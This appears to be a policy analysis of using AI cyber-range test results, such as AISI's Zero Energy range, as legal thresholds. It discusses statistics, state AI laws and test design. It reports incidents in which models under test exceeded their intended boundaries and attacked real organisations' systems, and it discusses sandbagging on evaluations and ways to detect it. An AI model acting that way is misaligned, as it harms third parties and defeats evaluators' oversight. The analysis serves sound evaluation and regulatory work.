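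A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten attempts, the interval is about 7% to about 65%. A model with a true rate below this range would succeed three or more times in less than 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a rate above it would succeed three or fewer times in less than 2.5% of them.

| Model and range | Complete runs | 95% interval | Which side of 50%? |
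|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | Below |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview (later), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview (later), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Unclear |

With ten runs, the interval lies entirely on one side of 50% only if the model succeeds 0, 1, 9 or 10 times. AISI gave some older models only five runs with the full token budget. Five failures in five runs give an interval of 0 to 52%, so a regulator couldn't rule out a 50% success rate from that result alone. The step scores provide further evidence, because a model that stalls halfway every time is unlikely to be close to finishing.

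The improvement from three to six is also uncertain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. The later version also finished a range the earlier one couldn't, which is better evidence of progress.

More runs would solve this problem. If a model succeeded in 120 of 200 runs, the interval would be about 53% to 67%, clearly above the line. A full-budget run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 200 runs would cost $17,000. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, which would bring the total to about $85,000. That is still a small expense for a decision that might keep a major product off the market. Testers can run many copies of a range at once, so the testing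 needn't take long.

A regulator can't learn how a model would do on a different network by repeating runs on the same range. If the range contains a weakness that suits the model, the model may exploit it 200 times out of 200 and still fail on the next network. To learn how the model does on networks in general, testers need more ranges, which are much more expensive than more runs.

### Zero Energy

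AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than its predecessors. Help Net Security reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another publication's summary, adds that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal in its review.

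A range without a planted route is more realistic, since real companies don't deliberately leave one, but a model's failure on it is harder to interpret. The Last Ones has a known solution, whereas nobody could be sure that Zero Energy had one until a model solved it. If Zero Energy had been unsolvable, a model's failure on it would have been very little evidence of whether the model was safe.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security gives the time and cost.

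| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would widen the interval to about 62–100%, still above 50%. So both models clearly pass a 50% line on this network, but twelve successes in twelve runs aren't enough to show that a model passes a 90% line.

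GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run to solve the range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines gave the five-hour figure, but a typical run took almost three times as long. The difference matters if a rule limits the time or money a model may use. With a ten-hour limit, most of the successful runs would have counted as failures.

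Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models on Zero Energy, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. A saturated range can therefore remain useful for comparing models a little longer if testers record measures such as time and cost as well as success.

AISI gave the models the goal but no hints. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour makes it less likely that the models were just recalling a published attack, although the underlying techniques may well have been in their training data.

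### How far the result carries over to real attacks

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is reasonable for the test conditions, because better tools or larger budgets could only have revealed more ability. But the models might do worse against a real company. The table sorts the known differences between the tests and a real attack by their likely effect.

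| Condition in the test | As a measure of real attacks, the result is |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | Too high for ordinary customers, about right for someone with an unprotected copy |
| Nobody responded to alarms | Too high |
| Some Windows protections were off | Too high for organisations that use them |
| Patches dated from before September 2026 | Too high for organisations that patch promptly, too low for those further behind |
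| A configuration error exposed internal systems | Too high for an attacker starting outside |
| The goal was a single scrambled password | Somewhat too high |
| The network was small | Probably too high |
| There were no cloud services | Unclear |
| There were no real users or neglected old systems | Too low |
| The internet was off | Too low |
| No human steered the model | Too low |

The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference. Zero Energy had automated protection on individual machines, but no security team or AI system to investigate alarms. As in most CTFs, the models could act conspicuously for hours without anyone cutting them off. However, many real companies have nobody watching at night. The 64 hours from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday are longer than either model's median run.

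The configuration error is harder to weigh. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no passwords. In effect, the test skipped a stage of the attack that it was meant to include. If an outside attacker had only an even chance of completing that stage, twelve successes in twelve would become about six. But many attackers do get a foothold, for example through a phishing email, and the test began roughly where they would. AISI's review had missed the error, and real networks contain such mistakes too.

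Among the Windows protections AISI disabled was Credential Guard, which keeps certain login secrets, such as passwords, in an isolated part of a machine's memory. It didn't work well inside the simulation. Disabling it might have helped the models, which were looking for a password hash (the scrambled form of a password), but Credential Guard protects only some of the places where Windows stores such secrets. AISI would have to repeat the test with it on to find out how much difference it makes.

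The hash gives an attacker administrative control over the research domain. Stealing files or encrypting the company's data would still have taken more work, but that work would probably have been easier than getting the hash.

Cloud services could push the result in either direction. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on outside providers for logins and other services, and that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. Cloud providers employ large security teams, which makes some attacks harder. They also expose login pages to the whole internet, and customers can easily misconfigure a service. Zero Energy can't show which effect is larger.

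Some of these differences raise the range result and others lower it, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The result probably overstates an attacker's chances against a company with prompt patching and an alert security team, but it could understate them against a company with old servers, no security staff at night and employees who click on phishing links.

The NCSC reads the result in much the same way. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

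That justifies closer scrutiny of these models, but it doesn't establish that either has met a bar such as "can compromise hardened organisations", because nobody has tested them on a sample of such organisations.

### Evidence from outside the ranges

Tests on real software partly support the range results. One of the zero-days GPT-6 Astra found for Irregular was in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, and the model wrote an exploit that let it run commands on the server. So its ability to find new routes isn't confined to AISI's simulations. But Astra's many failures in Irregular's tests show that a perfect score on one range doesn't mean it can break into everything.

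UK AISI also used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own cloud platform. Over two weeks, the models and the AISI engineers and security staff working alongside them found several real problems, which AISI fixed. The exercise is useful evidence about cloud systems, which Zero Energy lacks, but it doesn't show what the models could have done alone.

The security firm XBOW tested Mythos Preview and found another reason to prefer ranges to isolated puzzles, according to The Decoder. Many vulnerabilities arise only from a system's configuration, or from how individually secure parts interact. The model's performance fell more when it lost access to a running system than when it lost the source code, even when the flaw was in the code. XBOW also found that the model was worse at judgement than at detecting flaws, and rated it only "mediocre" at deciding which commands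 were safe to run. This weakness matters more in a monitored network than on these ranges.

In 2026, models under test also reached the systems of real organisations, usually because of errors in the test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three such cases. OpenAI disclosed another, in which a model attacked a real website it mistook for part of the exercise. OpenAI also lists a UK AISI range test among the incidents in which its models exceeded the intended boundaries. UK AISI says the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs on two ranges.

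These incidents show that models can compromise real targets as well as simulated ones. They also weaken the objection that ranges are unrealistic because they have no human defenders. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so a range without defenders was a fairly accurate model of those two.

These incidents can't provide a success rate, though. Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that figure mostly reflects how rarely a test environment gave a model any route to a real system. We also don't know how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter. The targets weren't a random sample of organisations, and OpenAI says the incidents it disclosed involved reduced safeguards that didn't reflect ordinary use.

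GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, yet it failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. A rule that cleared any model unable to solve Zero Energy would have cleared GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.6 Sol didn't act alone in the breach, but it is still a strong reason not to treat failure on a hard range as proof that a model is safe.

Criminal attacks provide weaker evidence. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which Engadget identifies as the Department for Work and Pensions. Engadget also reports that some of the department's online services were down for days. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran the whole attack or only helped someone write an email. A regulator can't use these cases to check a test score without knowing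 which models the attackers used and how much the models did.

### How long a range lasts

All three ranges went from unsolved to solved very quickly. The table uses model release dates, or the month of AISI's report where AISI tested a new version of an existing model.

| Range | Last leading model to fail every run | First model to succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months |
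| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Later Mythos Preview, May 2026 | About a month |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About two months |

The gaps are short partly because companies now release models so often. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* shows the pace better. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April, and a model released five months later could finish the much harder Zero Energy every time.

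GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 also came close to completing the whole of The Last Ones by the time AISI compared open and hosted models in the summer, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If open-weight models stayed about seven months behind on this range, they would match Mythos Preview's April result around November 2026. The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's abilities during 2027.

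AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's experts had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as Engadget reports.

AISI estimated that the length of the narrow tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would roughly double during a five-month build. For a range that took five months to build to then stay unsolved for two years, it would have to require tasks about 72 times longer than the best models could handle when the work began (2 to the power of 29/4.7). Engineers could perhaps design something that difficult by planting a route through it, but without a planted route they couldn't know whether the range was very hard or impossible.

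AISI plans to change Zero Energy. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A model could fail the new version after passing the old one, so a law that referred to "Zero Energy" without specifying the version would soon be ambiguous.

Suppose a law banning the release of any model that could finish The Last Ones had come into force in March 2026. It would have covered no public model at first, but would have covered Mythos Preview a month later. By the summer it would have covered, or nearly covered, the leading models of at least two companies, and by the end of the year perhaps some models that anyone can download. The legislature would then have had to choose between banning almost every new leading model and not enforcing the law.

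## What a law needs from a test

A regulator who uses a test to ban a product may have to defend the result in court against a company with a lot of money at stake, whereas researchers who find that their test was too easy can say so and build a harder one. A legal test therefore has to meet five requirements that a research test can often ignore. Different testers must get the same result, developers must be able to tell in advance whether their models comply, the test must be hard to game, its results must hold up in court, and somebody must have the power to update it.

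### A single score against these requirements

Scores vary with the tester's tools, budget and number of runs, and the Frontier Model Forum says the lack of standard methods makes it difficult to compare developers' results. A law could specify all these settings so that testers' scores agree, but the scores would then understate what some models can do.

A developer can decide how much computing to use before it trains a model, but it is harder to know in advance what the model will score on a cyber test. Testing unfinished versions during training gives some warning, but a better scaffold could still raise the finished model's score a month after release.

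A legal limit also reverses the developer's incentives. A high cyber score is good publicity today, so developers have a reason to show a model's full ability. If a score above 40% made a model illegal, developers would want to score just below that. They could do so by testing half-heartedly, or by training the model to fail one kind of puzzle while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. A regulator who saw only the score would be unlikely to notice.

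In court, the developer's lawyers would ask how the score relates to harm, and researchers don't yet have a good answer. The lawyers would also look for faulty tasks. On a 40-task test with a limit of 40%, a model exceeds the limit once it solves 17 tasks, so one faulty task can change the outcome of the case.

Finally, universities and companies own many of the existing tests, and they can change the tasks or the scoring weights whenever they like. A law that relies on a test needs a public body that can freeze a version, replace it and adjust the limit. The US computer controls lacked such an arrangement, so officials had to keep using MTOPS for years.

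Existing commitments require less than this. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but the text said only that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (reported in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### What current rules say about baselines and tests

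California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helped a gang shut down a chain of hospitals would seem to fall outside this cyber clause, however much uplift it gave, and the clause on assisting people covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.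 Trials with novices are therefore poor evidence for the cyber clause, and cyber ranges are better. The law doesn't say whether someone who types in a goal and walks away has supervised the attack.

The law sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.) A rival's open-weight release therefore doesn't raise the baseline, although it would under Microsoft's policy. But the baseline has no fixed date, so it rises as other sources improve. The exclusion also has a gap, because if someone uses a model to write a guide and posts it on a website, a developer could argue that the website is the source. That would gradually add AI output to the baseline.

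The exclusion probably matters little for cyberattacks, though, because it covers information that a model outputs, while the cyber clause covers conduct. If a model broke into a power company unaided, its developer could hardly defend itself by pointing out that the techniques were on the internet.

SB 53 doesn't specify a cyber test. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use, but it doesn't require those thresholds to be numerical. Jackson and colleagues describe the law as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards, which goes further than the text.

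The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. This rewards vague wording, because a company that promised to act on a tenfold cut in attack costs, as Magic did, would be easier to catch than one that promised to act on "significant" uplift. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also rewrite its thresholds if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

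By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for a cyber threshold too, but the law applies them only to definitions based on computing and revenue. The department also can't make the changes itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, along with a requirement for independent audits.

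The governor of New York signed a final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same cyber clause and exclusion as California's law. It names no cyber test, but it allows a new office within the Department of Financial Services to make rules to implement the act and to consider extra reporting requirements. The office could perhaps make developers publish their scores on a standard test, but it probably could not make a particular score binding, because the act lets developers define their own thresholds.

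Illinois' SB 315 has the same exclusion, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. It probably names no cyber test either, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions no such test. The act's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer's framework must address the thresholds the developer itself uses, so an auditor may be checking a company against a standard the company wrote. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says a state agency will recommend updates to the act in its reports.

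The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, also has them set their own risk tiers. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code allows a developer to compare its model with a similarly safe one. This can prevent needless assessments of minor updates, but it makes another AI model the baseline, which California's law avoids.

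Such a comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the older model. If each new model is compared with the last one cleared, small increases in risk can add up. A drafter can prevent this by allowing comparisons only with models that have had a full assessment of their own.

### Published tasks, secret tasks and hidden ability

Anyone can rerun a published test, so its results are easy to contest. But developers can train on the tasks, deliberately or not. Under a legal limit, the larger worry is that a developer trains its model to fail or refuse those tasks. A regulator can keep a second, secret set of equal difficulty and compare the results. A model that solves 20% of the published tasks and 60% of the secret ones may well have been trained to fail or refuse the published ones, while a model with the opposite pattern has probably seen the solutions. Building two sets costs roughly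 twice as much as building one, and the regulator has to show that they are equally hard.

Test tasks are hard to keep secret. If testers reach a hosted model over the internet, the developer's servers receive every task. Testers can avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but then they have to protect a copy of the weights from theft.

A developer that fails a secret test can't check it for mistakes, and the tester may miss them too, as AISI's own review missed the configuration error in Zero Energy. A court could appoint an independent expert to inspect the tasks in confidence, but this is slower and the developer has to rely on the expert's judgement. Or the regulator could show the developer the tasks after the decision, which is fairer but means they can't be used again. If each decision used 20 tasks, a bank of 60 would last for three disputes.

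A law could hold the regulator's test reports to the terms SB 53 sets for the documents developers publish. Developers may remove sensitive passages, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

A model may also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This may mislead the developer as much as the regulator. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already. This method requires access to the weights or the developer's training tools, and the trained copy may be better at hacking than the original. The developer can also argue that the extra training taught the copy something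 new, and a court would struggle to tell which explanation was right.

California and New York require developers to report some kinds of deception by a model, including deception that subverts the developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deliberately failing a cyber test might qualify. But developers can only report deception they know about. For deception that nobody notices, the best protection may be the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend for thresholds in general. If testers think a score could be ten points too low, they can set the limit ten points lower and accept that it will catch some harmless models.

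A law also has to state the tester's budget in either money or tokens. A fixed sum buys more as prices fall, as with Magic's $1 million of computing. If the price halves, a budget for ten attempts at a task with a 5% success rate pays for 20, and the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 64%. A token budget would keep the model's result the same, which is better for legal certainty, but the test would increasingly understate what attackers can afford. A budget in money seems preferable, and the regulator could make it more predictable by updating the price list only once a year.

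The regulator also needs enough money for many attempts. New York's act charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and a law could fund testing the same way. Developers would then have reason to argue for small test budgets, because they would be paying for them.

### Three legal uses of a score

A law can treat a score as the violation itself, as a presumption that the developer may rebut, or as a trigger for a wider assessment. To see how much the choice matters, suppose testers try a model called Heron on 20 secret, hardened networks, and it takes over 11 of them, or 55%. Its developer then proves that three of those 11 networks contained a mistake that let Heron skip most of the attack. Heron's score falls to 40% if the court counts those three as failures, or to 47% if it drops them from the test.

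| Legal use | Heron at 55% | Heron at 40% or 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Violation above 50% | Release is illegal | Release is legal |
| Presumption above 50% | Release is illegal unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Release is legal |
| Trigger above 30% | Wider assessment | Wider assessment |

If the law treats the score as the violation, cases are quick and everyone knows the rule. The court only has to decide whether the testers ran the test properly. But the whole case then depends on three faulty networks, and nobody asks what else Heron can do. A test has to be better for this use than for any other, and no current cyber test is good enough.

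A presumption gives the developer a chance to produce better evidence. Suppose the court lets the three faulty networks count, but the developer pays for a retest on 40 new ones, and Heron takes control of 16. That suggests its true success rate is below 50%, but doesn't show this with 95% confidence. The outcome therefore depends on the standard of proof. The developer should win if it only has to show that Heron is more likely than not below the limit, but it may well lose if it needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard.

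SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof this way to protect whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that protected activity, such as reporting a danger, was probably a factor in a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The same reasoning applies to cyber tests, because a developer usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does. But a presumption favours companies that can afford retests, and a company that pays for enough of them will eventually get a good result by luck. The law should therefore count every retest, including those with bad results.

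The limit can be lower when the score only triggers an assessment, because a mistake then leads to an unnecessary assessment rather than a blocked product. Heron exceeds 30% however the faulty networks are counted, so nobody has to argue about them. Suppose a three-month assessment then finds that Heron can exploit an unknown flaw in current database software and that it breaks into nearly every unpatched office network it tries. The original test could not have revealed the second ability because all its networks were hardened.

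The law still has to specify what the developer may do during those three months. If the developer can publish Heron's weights before the assessment is finished, the assessment comes too late. But if it has to wait, a slow regulator can keep a harmless model off the market. One compromise is to allow monitored access but not release of the weights during the assessment, and to give the regulator a deadline.

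Today's tests are most defensible when used as a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar sequence for developers. They could use training compute to decide which models to examine, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities have materially changed.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

A wider assessment has to turn several results into one decision. The Frontier Model Forum calls this current best practice, because a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It suggests checking whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

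- planning attacks
- finding new zero-day exploits
- developing complex malware
- gaining greater access within a system
- attacking hardened targets without help

But the Forum also says it remains unclear which combination of evidence is enough. The broader approach is probably more accurate than a single score, but it does worse on two of the things a law needs from a test: two assessors could weigh the same results differently, and a developer couldn't predict the verdict.

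Jackson and colleagues propose making the weighing explicit. They object to thresholds that treat a model as risky just above a line and safe just below it. They would instead estimate probabilities with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can write expert-level malware, and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Analysts give every node a starting probability and state how strongly it depends on the nodes that feed into it. When a test result comes in, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

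A very small network for Heron might have one main node, for whether Heron can break into typical hardened companies, and two pieces of evidence, its range score and its exploit of a previously unknown flaw. If analysts judge each result to be four times as likely with the ability as without it, each result multiplies the odds that Heron has the ability by four.

| Experts' starting estimate | After the range score | After the unknown flaw as well |
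|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

If the law restricted models with a probability above 75%, Heron would be restricted in the second and third rows but not in the first. The test results are the same in every row, so the experts' starting estimate determines whether Heron is restricted. The calculation also assumes the two results are independent evidence. Skill at ranges and skill at finding flaws overlap, so the second result should probably count for less. A network can account for the overlap, but someone has to estimate it.

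An expert's confidence also affects how much new data can change an estimate, so an overconfident expert can outweigh a good deal of evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as an imaginary sample, which is larger when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert expects a model to succeed in 10% of runs, and that estimate has the weight of 20 runs. If the model then succeeds in six of ten real runs, the combined estimate is 27% ((2 + 6) / 30). If the expert's estimate had the weight of only five runs, the combined estimate would be 43%.

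Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and experts disagree about how severe the threats are. Industry reports are an important source for baselines, but companies may exaggerate some threats in them to increase demand for security products. Networks also tend to treat attacks as either successes or failures, which leaves out partial successes. Analysts have to review both the structure and the numbers regularly, which is a heavy burden when models' abilities grow so quickly. Nobody can yet check a network's results against past catastrophes, because no suitable dataset exists. The researchers point to fields with similar gaps, such as shipping, where analysts have used these networks to study rare collisions.

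The network's main advantage for a court is that its assumptions are visible. A developer could challenge the 20% starting estimate or the factor of four directly, and both sides could calculate how much the verdict would change. That is harder when a committee says it has considered all the evidence. A regulator could also publish the network before any model reached the limit, so that developers knew how the regulator would weigh each result.

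The legislature would still have to choose the limit. If a network calculates an 80% probability that Heron is dangerous, the legislature would have to decide whether 80% is too high. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide what risk is intolerable, and they warn that the people exposed to the risk may have little say.
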